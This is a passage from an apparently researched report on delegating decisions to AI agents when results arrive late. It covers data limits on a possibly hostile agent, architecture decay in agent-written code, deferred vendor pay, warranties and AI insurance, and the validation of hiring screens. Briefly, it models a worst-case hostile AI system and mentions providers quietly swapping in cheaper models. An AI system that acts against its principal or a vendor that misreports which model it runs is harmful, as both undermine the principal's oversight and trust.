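Limiting the information breaks that symmetry. Suppose the principal withholds data that could identify patients who are almost certain not to benefit, so that even the least promising patients the AI system can single out have a one in three chance of benefiting. It still allows data that identify patients who certainly will. With these limits the best number to treat is 150. A friendly system finds 150 who benefit. The worst a hostile one can do is pick a group in which 50 benefit and 100 don't, for a score of −50:

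5/8 × (−50) + 3/8 × 150 = +25

So the principal should still delegate, but with a much lower treatment rate and deliberately uneven limits on the data the AI system sees. In groups where most people benefit, the imbalance is reversed. The system may see data that single out people the treatment would fail, but the principal limits data that single out certain successes.

Fudenberg and Liang also derive the order in which the principal should extend authority, starting with the groups whose chance of benefiting is closest to one half. In their example, 4/9 of patients aged 18–39 benefit from treatment, as do 7/10 of those aged 40–75 and 1/10 of the oldest group. A very cautious principal relies on the AI system for none of them. As it becomes less cautious, it adds the youngest group, then the middle one, then the oldest. The oldest group comes last because the principal already knows that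 treating nobody in it is nearly right, so the AI system could improve decisions only slightly but could do a lot of damage.

Most real schemes do the reverse and start with routine cases where the answer is nearly always the same, as Utah did with renewals. Utah wanted to save physicians' time, which the model does not count as a benefit. A principal who instead hopes the agent will make better decisions than its staff will learn little from cases that anyone would get right.

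To use the model, a principal has to know each group's chance of benefiting, which requires data on past outcomes. The principal also has to guarantee how much the AI system can infer from its data, which is hard with a system that finds patterns nobody expected. The model covers only one round, so it can't show when to loosen a cap. But its treatment of the cap does suit long lags, because a principal can count how many people the agent treated today even if it takes two years to learn whether they were the right ones.

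### Why software passes its tests and then resists change

Software architecture is harder to commit to in stages, because the later steps build on the first. Suppose an agent writes an ordering system for the machine-parts company in which 12 components each have their own code for calculating prices. All the tests pass, because every price is correct.

The company then asks for discounts on large orders, and the agent adds the same few lines in 12 places. Next it asks for different taxes in different countries, which means another 12 edits. The third request is for prices negotiated by individual customers, which have to work with and without a discount, and with and without foreign tax. Three yes-or-no conditions make eight combinations, so 12 separate calculations create 96 cases to get right. There would be only eight if one part of the system calculated every price. The original tests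 could not have revealed this problem because they checked what the system did, not how many places a later change would require editing.

The evidence on whether AI makes such problems worse is mixed. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled experiment with 151 participants, nearly all professional developers. Developers first added a feature to a web application with or without an AI assistant. The assistant cut the median time by about 31%. Other developers then extended the resulting code without AI. They took about as long whether or not the original code had been written with AI, and the quality of their results did not differ significantly either.

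That is reassuring about people who use an assistant and still decide on the design themselves. It is weaker evidence about agents that choose an architecture alone. The experiment also covered just one later change to a fairly small program, while the trouble in the pricing example appears with the third change.

*SlopCodeBench* (2026) tests agents over longer sequences, using 20 problems whose requirements change in stages, 93 in all. The agents have to extend their own earlier code without being told how to structure it. None of the 11 models tested completed a whole problem, and the best passed about 17% of the stages. The code became more repetitive as it grew in roughly nine runs out of ten, and its complexity became more concentrated in a few functions in about eight out of ten. Instructions to write cleaner code improved the initial code but didn't stop the decline. Newer models may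 do better, and the low scores partly reflect strict tests, but this decline would still worry an architect.

The benchmark also suggests a way to get evidence early. Before accepting an agent's design, a company can write down three changes it might want, keep them from the agent, and have a different agent or developer attempt them on a copy of the system. Within days, the company can see how many files they had to change and how many hours they needed. This is still a proxy, because the third change the company actually needs may be one nobody thought of. But a bad architecture does harm partly by making changes difficult, so the rehearsal measures something closer to the late outcome than the original tests do.

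### Keeping the choice reversible

A company can also make a wrong choice easier to undo. The main tool is an *interface*, a fixed set of requests through which one part of a system uses another. If every part of the ordering system reads the database directly, replacing the database means changing every part, but if they all go through one interface, only the code behind it has to change.

An interface is a real option because it takes extra work now but makes a later change easier. Suppose an interface to a database takes two weeks to build. By the time the company discovers that it chose the wrong database, 40 parts depend on it, and changing each one takes a week. With the interface, the switch takes three weeks of work instead of 40, which saves 37. If there is a 10% chance of needing to switch, the interface saves 3.7 weeks on average and is worth building. At a 5% chance, it saves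 1.85 weeks on average, which is less than it takes to build. A company that puts an interface around everything will spend time building many that it never needs. Cheap coding agents reduce the cost of rewriting those 40 parts, which weakens the case for an interface, but they help less with years of stored data or with customers whose own software depends on the old system.

Programmers often keep a *decision record*, a page or so listing the options, the reasons for the choice and the assumptions behind it. An agent should write one when it makes the choice, because an explanation it gives two years later may be made up to fit the code. The most useful entry is the assumption that would change the decision if false, such as "fewer than 10,000 orders a day". Someone can check that figure every month, long before anyone can judge the whole architecture.

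Finally, the company can set review dates according to how much work it would take to reverse the decision. If five parts will depend on the database by June and 40 by the end of the following year, the company could still reverse the decision in June with about five weeks' work. It will have less evidence then, perhaps only from the rehearsed changes and the first real one. It would have better evidence after two years, but by then it may have little choice except to keep the database.

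## Deferred payment, warranties and insurance

A company that can't cheaply replace its database can still shift part of the loss to someone else if the choice turns out badly. It can hold back some of the vendor's fee until the outcome is known, ask for a warranty or buy insurance. These arrangements don't require anyone to judge the decision on the day it is made.

### The best date to pay

*Only Time Will Tell* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2021) analyzes when to pay someone whose care nobody can observe. The longer the payer waits, the more the payer can learn from the results about how careful the payee was. But the payee usually values later money less than the payer does, so waiting also makes the payment more expensive.

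Suppose a vendor can spend $10,000 on testing a supplier-picking agent before delivery, and the firm can't see whether it does. A supplier picked by a tested agent has a 90% chance of getting through each year without a serious failure. With an untested agent, the chance is 60%. The firm offers a bonus, which is the vendor's only pay, if no failure has happened by a set date. The vendor values money 15% less for each year it has to wait, while the firm doesn't mind when it pays. For the vendor to run the tests, a bonus of b paid after t years must satisfy

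b × 0.85ᵗ × (0.9ᵗ − 0.6ᵗ) = $10,000

| Payment date | Chance of no failure, tested | Chance of no failure, untested | Bonus needed | Average cost to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 95% | 77% | $62,300 | $59,100 |
| 1 year | 90% | 60% | $39,200 | $35,300 |
| 2 years | 81% | 36% | $30,800 | $24,900 |
| 3 years | 73% | 22% | $31,700 | $23,100 |
| 5 years | 59% | 8% | $44,000 | $26,000 |

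Even an untested agent will probably have a clean record at six months, so a bonus paid then has to be very large to make testing worthwhile for the vendor. A clean record at five years is strong evidence of care, but the vendor heavily discounts a payment that far off. The bonus costs the firm least if it is paid just after three years.

The 2019 working-paper version of *Only Time Will Tell* gives the general rule. It measures how informative a clean record is by

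I(t) = 1 − (chance of no failure without care) / (chance of no failure with care)

and the payer should wait as long as I grows faster, in percentage terms, than the cost of waiting. In the example, I rises by 27% in the third year and by 14% in the fourth. Each year of waiting raises the cost by 18%, so the third year is worth waiting for and the fourth isn't.

The best payment date is earlier if the vendor can demand more money. Under the three-year contract, the vendor makes an average profit of $4,200 after paying for the tests. If it won't take the job for less than $20,000, the firm should pay after one year. Because the firm has to pay more, weaker evidence is enough to make testing worthwhile, and paying sooner reduces the value lost to delay. Keeping the three-year bonus and adding cash up front would cost the firm about $38,900, compared with $35,300 for paying after one year. If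 the evidence comes in two bursts, the best contract may have two payment dates. A small vendor that can't afford to depend on a single payment date would need its pay spread over more dates.

With a *clawback*, the firm pays at once and takes money back after a failure. *Regulating Deferred Incentive Pay* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2014) examines proposals to require both deferral and clawbacks in banking. The agent in the paper has to win business, which can be observed immediately, and exercise diligence, which can be observed only gradually. An AI vendor that has to sign up customers and test its product is in much the same position.

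With a clawback, the vendor doesn't have to wait to be paid, but the firm can recover the payment only if the vendor still has the money. If the vendor thinks it has a 30% chance of going out of business within three years, either arrangement gives it 30% less incentive, and the sum at stake has to rise from $31,700 to about $45,000 to compensate. If the supplier fails after the vendor has closed, a firm that deferred the bonus still has the money, while one that relied on a clawback has only a claim against a company with no assets.

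### What a bonus can change

An AI model doesn't receive the bonus, so it can only influence the people who build and run the model. They can test the agent for longer, watch for errors after delivery, warn customers about any they find, and refuse the kinds of decision the agent makes badly. They can also run the model they promised. Saig, Garbuz and colleagues point out in *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) that a provider can save money by quietly switching to a cheaper model, and they cite earlier work which found that customers can hardly detect the switch from the answers alone.

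Money has less effect on things the vendor doesn't control. A company that builds a hiring agent on another company's model usually can't retrain that model. If nobody knows how to test whether an agent can foresee a steel shortage, a vendor offered a bonus still won't have a test by the delivery date. The customer also affects the outcome. A new employee may fail because the agent chose badly or because the manager never trained them, and a vendor about to lose $31,700 will blame the lack of training.

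A bonus can also reward the wrong thing. If the firm pays a bonus for each hire who stays two years, the vendor could tune its agent to prefer applicants who are unlikely to get another offer. The firm also never sees how rejected applicants would have done, so no payment can depend on it. A vendor paid for successful hires therefore has little reason to care how many better applicants its agent turned away.

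### Paying for a closer look

When some evidence is available immediately, a firm can make payment depend on an inspection instead of waiting for the final outcome. *Clause for Concern*, by Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues, gives the example of AI-written code. Compiling the code costs almost nothing and gives a rough idea of its quality. A programmer's review tells the firm more but costs money. The firm first announces which compilation results will lead to a review and what it will pay in each case. The vendor then chooses which model to use.

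Inspection can cost as much as the firm would otherwise gain from the work. Suppose a good model costs the vendor $1 per task and a useless one costs nothing. The good model's work is worth $2 to the firm, but the first check can't distinguish it from the useless model's work, and a review that does so costs $1. To get good work, the firm has to pay $1 to the vendor and $1 to the reviewer, which leaves it with no gain.

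A more informative first check helps. Saig and colleagues used data on three older OpenAI models to calculate the best contract for a set of question-answering tasks. The cheap check was whether an answer had more than 250 characters, and the expensive one was a person comparing it with a reference answer. Under the best contract, the firm sends only short answers for comparison and pays $0.47 for each one that beats the reference. It pays $0.03 for each long answer. If a good answer is worth $2 to the firm, it gains $1.00 per task on average, 14% more than under the best contract without a selective second check.

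For coding tasks, they assumed a first round of two tests and an optional second round of eight. When tests are cheap, the firm should run the second round if the code passes both first-round tests. When tests cost more, it should run the second round only if the code fails both. When tests are very expensive, it should skip the second round.

The firm could save money by inspecting at random. Reviewing one task in 100 and multiplying the reward by 100 gives the vendor the same average incentive for a hundredth of the reviewing cost. Reviewing one in 1,000 for a reward 1,000 times as large would be cheaper still, and this can continue indefinitely, so the model has no best contract. One way Saig and colleagues fix this is by not letting an inspected task earn more than an uninspected one.

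Both papers assume that the inspection immediately reveals something about the vendor's choice. A reviewer might approve a supplier picked by a tested agent 52% of the time and one picked by an untested agent 50% of the time. A bonus for approval would then have to be $500,000 to justify $10,000 of testing. When a decision's result takes two years to appear, the firm would do better to inspect what already exists, such as the vendor's test records and logs of which model it ran, and to defer payment for the result.

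### How soon sellers count an outcome

Some vendors already charge by outcome, but they count the outcome within days. Fin, a customer service agent, costs $0.99 per outcome. Most outcomes are resolutions, meaning the customer either confirmed that the answer helped or asked for nothing more. After 24 hours of silence, Fin's operator assumes the problem is solved. As a small clawback, it cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation, even in another billing period. The published rules don't include a refund for cases where the customer gives up and phones instead.

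Zendesk waits 72 hours, then has a language model read the conversation to judge whether the agent solved the problem. It charges only for resolutions that pass (Zendesk, 2026). This is stricter than counting silence as a resolution, but the seller's own AI system decides whether the buyer owes money, and it sees only the text of the conversation. If the agent gave someone wrong advice about a tax deadline, the conversation may look like a success until that person is fined.

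Fin also sorts sales prospects. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* lists a charge of $9.99 for each qualified prospect, due when the prospect qualifies rather than when they buy. The charge for turning a prospect away is $0.99. If that person would have become a good customer, the firm using Fin has paid for a mistake it will probably never discover.

A US government programme comes closer to the theory, although it covers technology-supported care in general, not just AI. Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, began a ten-year test called ACCESS in July 2026. Full payment depends on how many of an organisation's patients reach a target, such as lowering their blood pressure by 10 mmHg, according to CMS's *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions*. Medicare withholds half of its share of each payment until after a 12-month assessment, according to ArentFox Schiff's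 *CMS ACCESS Model Update*. The annual payment for a patient with early heart or metabolic risks is $360, of which Medicare's share is 80%, or $288, so $144 depends on results.

The measured result is still a proxy, since blood pressure after a year matters mainly because it predicts strokes and heart attacks that may be decades away. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, may randomly assign a small share of applicants to a control group, which should provide better evidence than the payments of whether the care works.

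### What model developers promise

Model developers promise very little in their standard contracts about whether an answer is right. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* provide outputs "as is", with no warranty that they are accurate. The terms exclude lost profits and limit other damages to the fees the customer paid "in the previous 12 months". An older version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* warrants that the service will match its documentation, but only while the contract runs. It does not warrant accuracy, and it also limits damages to a year's fees. OpenAI's Services Agreement makes the customer solely responsible for evaluating whether an output is accurate. Large customers may negotiate better terms, and a company that sells a finished hiring agent could offer its own warranty.

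These limits are low compared with the possible losses. The firm in the earlier example would lose $208,000 on a bad agent before it saw the first outcome. If it had paid $30,000 in fees that year, it could recover at most that amount, and probably less.

Delay may reduce even that. OpenAI's limit is based on the 12 months before the event that caused the liability. Anthropic's wording doesn't specify which date to count back from. If an arbitrator counted back from the date of the claim, a firm that had stopped using the service more than a year earlier would have paid no fees in that period and could recover nothing.

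### Insurance for AI errors

Insurers are starting to sell cover for AI errors while removing it from ordinary policies. From January 2027, Cowbell will offer small and medium-sized US businesses a policy that pays after an "AI Incident", according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). Incidents include an agent exceeding its authority, acting without a required approval, or producing inaccurate or unsafe output. The policy can cover money lost in a wrong payment, the cost of correcting output, and claims from others.

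Most of these events produce evidence soon after they happen. The case is harder when an agent chooses a supplier that looks sensible at the time but lets the firm down two years later. The agent stayed within its authority and its forecast may have been reasonable, so the insurer could argue that no incident took place.

Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes another start-up, which plans to monitor all of a company's agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk. An insurer with its own money at stake has good reason to monitor properly, but it can block only actions that look bad at the time.

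In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced an optional exclusion for generative AI in general liability policies. Fenwick explains that it removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. Jones Day (2026) argues that other existing policies may still cover some AI losses, such as a supply-chain disruption after a logistics platform fails. A bad hire rarely injures anyone or damages property, so this exclusion matters less for hiring than exclusions in professional liability policies, which cover faulty advice and services. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, reports that AI exclusions are becoming more common in both kinds of policy.

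Nobody knows yet how widely insurers will use AI exclusions. In Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), one specialist expects rapid adoption in most kinds of insurance but says this may not become clear until policies come up for renewal. Regulators have rejected fewer than 1% of the proposed exclusions, according to Big I's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*. Many other policies don't mention AI at all, and Rosanes (2026) warns in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that this could lead to disputes over claims.

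### When the claim arrives too late

Suppose a consultancy's agent picks a supplier for a client in 2027, and the client sues in 2029. Under an *occurrence* policy, the 2027 insurer pays, because the mistake happened that year. Professional liability insurance is usually *claims-made*, so the policy in force in 2029 pays, and only if it covers work done as far back as 2027. If the insurer added an AI exclusion at the 2028 renewal, the consultancy has no cover for a decision that was insured when the agent made it. The consultancy can sometimes buy an extension for late claims, but usually only within a limited time after the old policy ends.

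The insurer may also have failed by then. Bacudo (2026) reports in *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* that Cowbell's policy will be available on a "non-admitted" basis. In the US, this generally means that state guarantee funds won't pay claims if the insurer can't.

If the model is no longer available, the consultancy can't rerun the decision to show what the agent would have done with better information, or whether the vendor had switched to a cheaper version. Under its older terms, OpenAI deletes a customer's content within 30 days of the contract ending unless the law requires it to keep the content. A principal therefore needs its own copies of what the agent saw and recommended. It should also put deferred fees in an account that neither side controls, so that a vendor's bankruptcy or a customer's bad faith doesn't determine who gets the money.

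### What a seller's offer reveals

A vendor's willingness to wait for its money is some evidence that its product is reliable. Suppose vendors have already built their agents, and a firm lets each choose between $10,000 now and $31,700 in three years if there has been no failure. The later payment is worth about $14,200 today to a vendor that knows its agent has a 73% chance of avoiding failure, so that vendor will wait. It is worth about $4,200 to a vendor that knows its agent has a 22% chance, so that vendor will take the $10,000 now.

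But the choice depends on what the vendor believes, so a vendor that wrongly thinks its agent is good will also wait for payment. When outcomes take three years to arrive, the vendor may have had no more chance than its customers to discover the mistake.

A full warranty reveals less, because a vendor can build the cost of failures into its price. In the earlier example, the good agent made errors on 11% of decisions and the bad one on 14%, and each extra error cost $1,000. A vendor could repay the firm for every error by either agent and charge $30 more per decision for the bad one, though an applicant whom the agent wrongly rejected would get nothing. The firm would learn more about which agent it had bought from the price than from the warranty, but only if the vendor had estimated its own error rate correctly.

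## Validating hiring screens against later job performance

A hiring vendor can estimate its agent's error rate only by comparing the agent's scores with how people later did in the job. Employers have made such comparisons, called *validation*, for about a century, starting with written tests and interviews. The later measure of success, such as a supervisor's rating after a year, is the *criterion*. Validation usually produces a correlation between scores and the criterion, called the screen's *validity*. A validity of 0 means high scorers do no better than low scorers, and 1 would mean a perfect forecast.

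Real screens have validities much closer to 0 than to 1, but even a weak screen can be valuable to a firm with many applicants. If a firm hires the top tenth of applicants by score, its hires should outperform the average applicant by about 1.75 standard deviations times the validity. With a validity of 0.3, that is roughly half a standard deviation. If one standard deviation of performance is worth $20,000 a year, the screen earns the firm about $10,500 a year per hire.

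### Waiting for results or testing present employees

In a *predictive* study, researchers score applicants and later measure the job performance of those hired. In the cleanest version, the firm hides the scores from managers and ignores them when hiring. Low scorers then get jobs too, and managers can't treat people differently because of their scores. But few firms will pay for a screen and not use it. If they use it, they never see how the low scorers would have performed, and the scores may affect who gets training.

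The study also takes a long time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a validity of 0.25, a firm needs results for about 123 people. At four hires a week, hiring them takes 31 weeks, and if performance is measured two years after hiring, the firm must wait another two years for the last results. Even then, a measured validity of 0.25 could reflect a true validity anywhere from about 0.08 to 0.41.

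A *concurrent* study avoids the wait by comparing current employees' scores on the screen with ratings the firm already has. But current employees don't represent applicants well. Many of the people who struggled have left. Those who remain have no job at stake, so they may try less hard and exaggerate less. They may also have learned at work what the screen measures. A coding exercise could look valid because good engineers picked up the relevant skills in their first two years, even if it can't identify which applicants would do so.

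Software makes a third design, the backtest, quick to run. An agent can score 2,000 old applications in an afternoon, and the firm can compare those scores with what it now knows about the people it hired. The results can mislead if the model's training data includes some of those people's later careers, or if applicants write differently now that AI can draft a cover letter. The firm also has to use the original applications, because an up-to-date résumé would list the promotions that the scores are meant to predict.

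### Ratings, sales and length of service

How well a screen appears to work also depends on how job performance is measured. Supervisors' ratings can cover the whole job, but supervisors disagree with each other and may favour people they like. Sales figures are less open to dispute, but they depend partly on the territory each salesperson is given. Retention is easy to record, but good employees leave as well as bad ones.

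Suppose a firm's high-scoring salespeople sell $50,000 a month and stay for 14 months, while its low scorers sell $40,000 a month and stay for 20. The screen looks good on monthly sales but bad on retention, and it is harmful on total sales per hire, since high scorers bring in $700,000 each and low scorers $800,000. The firm should choose its criterion before it sees any results, or the vendor can report whichever one looks best.

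Random disagreement between supervisors makes a screen look worse than it is. Researchers correct for this by dividing the validity by the square root of the ratings' *reliability*, which is roughly the correlation between two supervisors' ratings of the same people. With a reliability of 0.6, a measured validity of 0.25 becomes 0.32. The correction can't remove a bias that supervisors share. If they all overrate confident talkers and an AI interviewer does too, the interviewer's validity will be too high with or without the correction.

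### Correcting for a narrow range of scores

A second correction deals with *range restriction*. If a firm hires mostly high scorers, its employees' scores are bunched together, which lowers the correlation between scores and performance. Similarly, height would look less useful in basketball if you studied only professionals, because hardly any of them are short.

Let r be the correlation among employees, and let u be the standard deviation of applicants' scores divided by that of employees' scores. (Some researchers define u the other way up.) The estimated correlation among all applicants is

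r_c = r·u/√(1 + r²(u² − 1))

If r is 0.25 and applicants' scores are 1.5 times as spread out as employees', then

r_c = 0.25 × 1.5/√(1 + 0.0625 × 1.25) ≈ 0.36

The correction formula assumes that the firm selected people on these scores, and that the same linear relationship between scores and performance holds for the people it rejected. Nobody has seen those people do the job, so the correction relies on an assumption about how they would have performed.

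Correcting first for unreliable ratings and then for range restriction raises a validity of 0.25 to about 0.46, so almost half of the final figure comes from the corrections. A principal should therefore ask a vendor for the uncorrected validity and the evidence behind each correction.

### The dispute over past corrections

Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about how large the second correction should be. For decades, most employers and researchers relied on meta-analyses, which pool many validation studies. Most of the pooled studies did not report how restricted their scores were, so reviewers estimated an average u from the few that did and applied it to all of them.

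Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, argued that this correction was often too large, especially in concurrent studies, where the firm had selected its employees by some means other than the new test. Suppose a firm hired the top tenth of applicants based on an interview, and interview scores have a correlation of 0.3 with the new test. The employees' test scores will be only about 4% less spread out than the applicants', so u is 1.04. A measured validity of 0.25 should rise to about 0.26, not 0.36.

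The table compares their revised figures with those in a well-known 1998 review by Schmidt and Hunter:

| Screen | Validity, 1998 review | Validity, Sackett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |

In a structured interview, every applicant gets the same job-related questions and the interviewer scores the answers on a fixed scale. These interviews may be the best predictor of job performance, according to *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance*, an article from SIOP, the field's main professional society. Cognitive ability tests previously had that reputation, but the estimated correlation between their scores and job performance has fallen from 0.51 to 0.31. For a firm that hires the top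 tenth of applicants by test score, this cuts the expected gain in performance from 0.9 standard deviations to 0.54.

*Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* (Oh, Le and Roth, 2023) challenged the reasons for leaving concurrent studies uncorrected. Other critics argued that the new estimates depend on too many subjective decisions, and that ignoring job complexity makes cognitive tests look worse than they are.

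Much of the disagreement depends on how closely a new test resembles whatever the firm used before. If the correlation between the old interview and the new test is 0.8 instead of 0.3, u rises from 1.04 to about 1.46, and a large correction is justified. Sackett and colleagues argue more convincingly that u shouldn't be borrowed from a different kind of study. But not knowing u isn't evidence that it equals 1, so some of the true validities may lie between the old and new figures.

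Even an undisputed average would not validate a particular product. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, the follow-up to the 2022 paper, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) stress how much validity varies between settings. For structured interviews, the middle 80% of estimated validities runs from 0.18 to 0.66. Those interviews had human interviewers, so a vendor that quotes 0.42 as the validity of its AI interviewer is assuming that the figure applies to its product, when it should be testing whether it does.

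### What the Uniform Guidelines require

US employers have had official instructions for validating hiring screens since 1978, when four federal agencies adopted the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*. The Guidelines apply to anything an employer uses to choose people, so they cover AI screens as well as written tests.

An employer first has to check for *adverse impact*, a substantially lower selection rate for one race, sex or ethnic group. Under the *four-fifths rule*, agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. If 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women pass a screen, the women's rate is 70% of the men's, which is below the threshold. If 50 women passed, the ratio would be 83%, which is above it. The rule is only a guide, because a low ratio in a small sample can be due to chance, and a smaller gap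 can still matter when the sample is large enough to reveal it.

A screen with an adverse impact needs evidence of validity, which can be of three types:

- *Criterion-related* evidence is a statistical link between scores and job performance, from a predictive or concurrent study.
- *Content* evidence shows that the screen is a sample of the job itself, such as a typing test for a typist.
- *Construct* evidence shows that the screen measures a trait, such as patience, and that the trait matters for doing the job well.

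Content evidence is the only type that normally requires no job performance data, because construct evidence should generally include a criterion-related study too. An agent could rely on content evidence if it gives programmers a realistic coding task, but not if it infers "leadership potential" from a video interview, because leadership potential is a trait rather than a sample of the work. Under the Guidelines, a seller's reputation, advertising, testimonials or number of customers cannot substitute for evidence of validity.

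Section 5J addresses the feedback lag. As printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), it lets an employer keep using a screen that is not yet fully validated if the employer already has "substantial evidence of validity" and, where feasible, has a study under way designed to produce the remaining evidence within a reasonable time. If the study then fails to show validity, the employer can't use section 5J as a defence. The employer therefore bears the risk of a bad result, which gives it a reason to assess the early evidence honestly.

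### Federal enforcement in late 2026

The Guidelines have lost most of their federal support. They help enforce the ban on *disparate impact*, which is harm to a protected group, intended or not, from a practice that the job does not justify. In September 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job discrimination law, planned to close nearly all pending charges based only on unintentional discrimination, according to Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers’ Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025).

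On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department issued an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. The opinion argues that an employer need only show that a practice is reasonable, is useful or serves a valid business purpose. It also presumes that aptitude tests and SAT scores are job-related and rejects the guidelines' requirement for validation studies, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Opinion Finds EEOC Disparate Impact Liability Guidelines Unconstitutional* (2026). Under this view, an employer would rarely have to show that an AI screen predicts job performance.

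According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, former agency leaders reply that the Supreme Court has never found the constitutional conflict the Justice Department describes. Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the right question about any screening device is still whether it measures what the job requires.

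The federal government has already removed the Guidelines from its own hiring rules, though OPM, its personnel office, still requires agencies to use job-related, professionally developed methods. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that, for private employers, the EEOC planned to publish its withdrawal in November 2026 and put it into effect in January 2027. The EEOC and the Justice Department both sent their withdrawals to the White House on October 16, and the government's *Executive Order Review Search Results* still listed both as pending several days later. The Guidelines therefore probably remain in force in early December, but may not for much longer.

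Withdrawing the Uniform Guidelines would not repeal the Civil Rights Act. Under the Act, once someone proves that a screen causes a disparate impact, the employer must prove that the screen is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Rejected applicants and state agencies could still sue. As National Law Review points out, employers would lose the accepted method of proving their case, although courts might continue to use it. An employer halfway through a two-year validity study could also lose the written protection of section 5J before the results come in.

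### Bias audits and other laws

Newer state, city and EU rules on hiring software mostly concern fairness between groups rather than validity. A program that chose applicants at random would do very well on the four-fifths rule despite having zero validity.

| Rule | Main requirements | Evidence that scores predict job performance |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | A yearly independent audit comparing selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity, with published results | None |
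| California's civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025 | No discriminatory use of automated systems; records kept for four years | Needed mainly to defend a screen that has an adverse impact |
| Colorado's AI act, as passed in 2024 | Reasonable care against discrimination, impact assessments and notices to applicants | A description of any performance measures used |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Risk management, suitable data, human oversight and a stated level of accuracy | An accuracy figure, but not necessarily for job performance |

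New York's audit doesn't require a minimum ratio between groups. Fines run up to $1,500 per violation, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, but state auditors criticised the city's enforcement in December 2025. In California, whether an employer tested for bias can count as evidence in a discrimination case. Colorado delayed the start of its act in 2025. Mills adds that since October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

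The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring validation. It classifies systems that filter or evaluate job applicants as high-risk and requires their providers to declare the systems' accuracy. But a provider could probably meet that requirement by reporting how often its system agrees with recruiters. In 2026 the EU postponed these requirements to December 2, 2027.

### Mobley v. Workday

In the most closely watched American case, the court has not yet considered whether the screening tools are valid. In 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software employers use to manage job applications, claiming that its screening tools discriminate. In May 2025 a federal judge provisionally allowed applicants to join a group claim for age discrimination, and more than 15,000 have done so, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). In June 2026 the judge also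 refused to dismiss claims under California law, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the group suing over age and to reject further group claims over race, sex, age and disability. The hearing is on March 9, 2027, according to Mills. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" and argues that there is no evidence its AI scored the people who joined. It adds that two different companies built the three disputed features, using different data, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on and how to configure them. More than 11,500 organisations use its software.

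If that description is right, it may help Workday in court, but it should worry Workday's customers. A screen that works differently at each employer has no single validity, so a study at a bank that hires analysts would be of little use to a hospital that uses different settings to hire porters. Most of the 11,500 organisations probably hire too few people for any one job to run their own study.

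### Field experiments on AI interviewers

A large employer can avoid most of these statistical problems by randomly assigning applicants to two hiring processes and counting the good employees each produces. It then needs no correction for range restriction, because it compares all applicants instead of only those who were hired.

In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) compared hiring screens with later job performance, using about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. In every group, human recruiters made the hiring decision based on the interview and a standardised test.

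Applicants interviewed by AI were 12% more likely to get an offer, 18% more likely to start work, and 17% more likely to start and still be there after 30 days. Professional recruiters had expected the AI interviews to do worse. Given a choice, 78% of applicants chose the AI interviewer. Transcripts showed that the AI interviews drew out more information relevant to the hiring decision.

The retention figure counts all applicants, not just the people who started. If human interviews led to 100 new workers and 70 of them lasted a month, AI interviews would lead to 118, of whom about 82 would last. The share who stayed would be 69% instead of 70%. The firm got more workers from the same number of applicants, and the extra ones were about as likely to stay. That helps a company that struggles to fill vacancies, but it isn't evidence that the AI interviews found better workers.

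In the experiment, the AI system asked the questions but people judged the answers, so the results don't show what would happen if the agent also chose whom to hire. The outcome at 30 days is a short-run proxy for job performance, which may be reasonable in call centres, where many people leave quickly, but would reveal little about an engineer.

In *Better Together*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned about 37,000 applicants for a junior developer job to ordinary résumé screening or to a process that began with an AI video interview, which helped decide who advanced. Those who advanced from either group had the same final interview, with interviewers who didn't know which route they had taken. About 53% from the AI route passed, compared with 29% from the résumé route. This is strong evidence that the AI interview predicted success in the final interview better than résumés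 did. But the final interview is itself a hiring screen, and the researchers still needed the candidates' job performance to know whether it had picked the right people.

### When the vendor updates the model

A validity study can end up describing old versions of an AI screen because the vendor has since updated it, as can happen with an investment agent's track record. Suppose the firm that needs 123 hires and two years of results for each uses a screen that its vendor updates every six months. The first version will choose 104 of the hires and the second will choose the other 19. When the last results come in, during week 135, the vendor will be on its sixth version.

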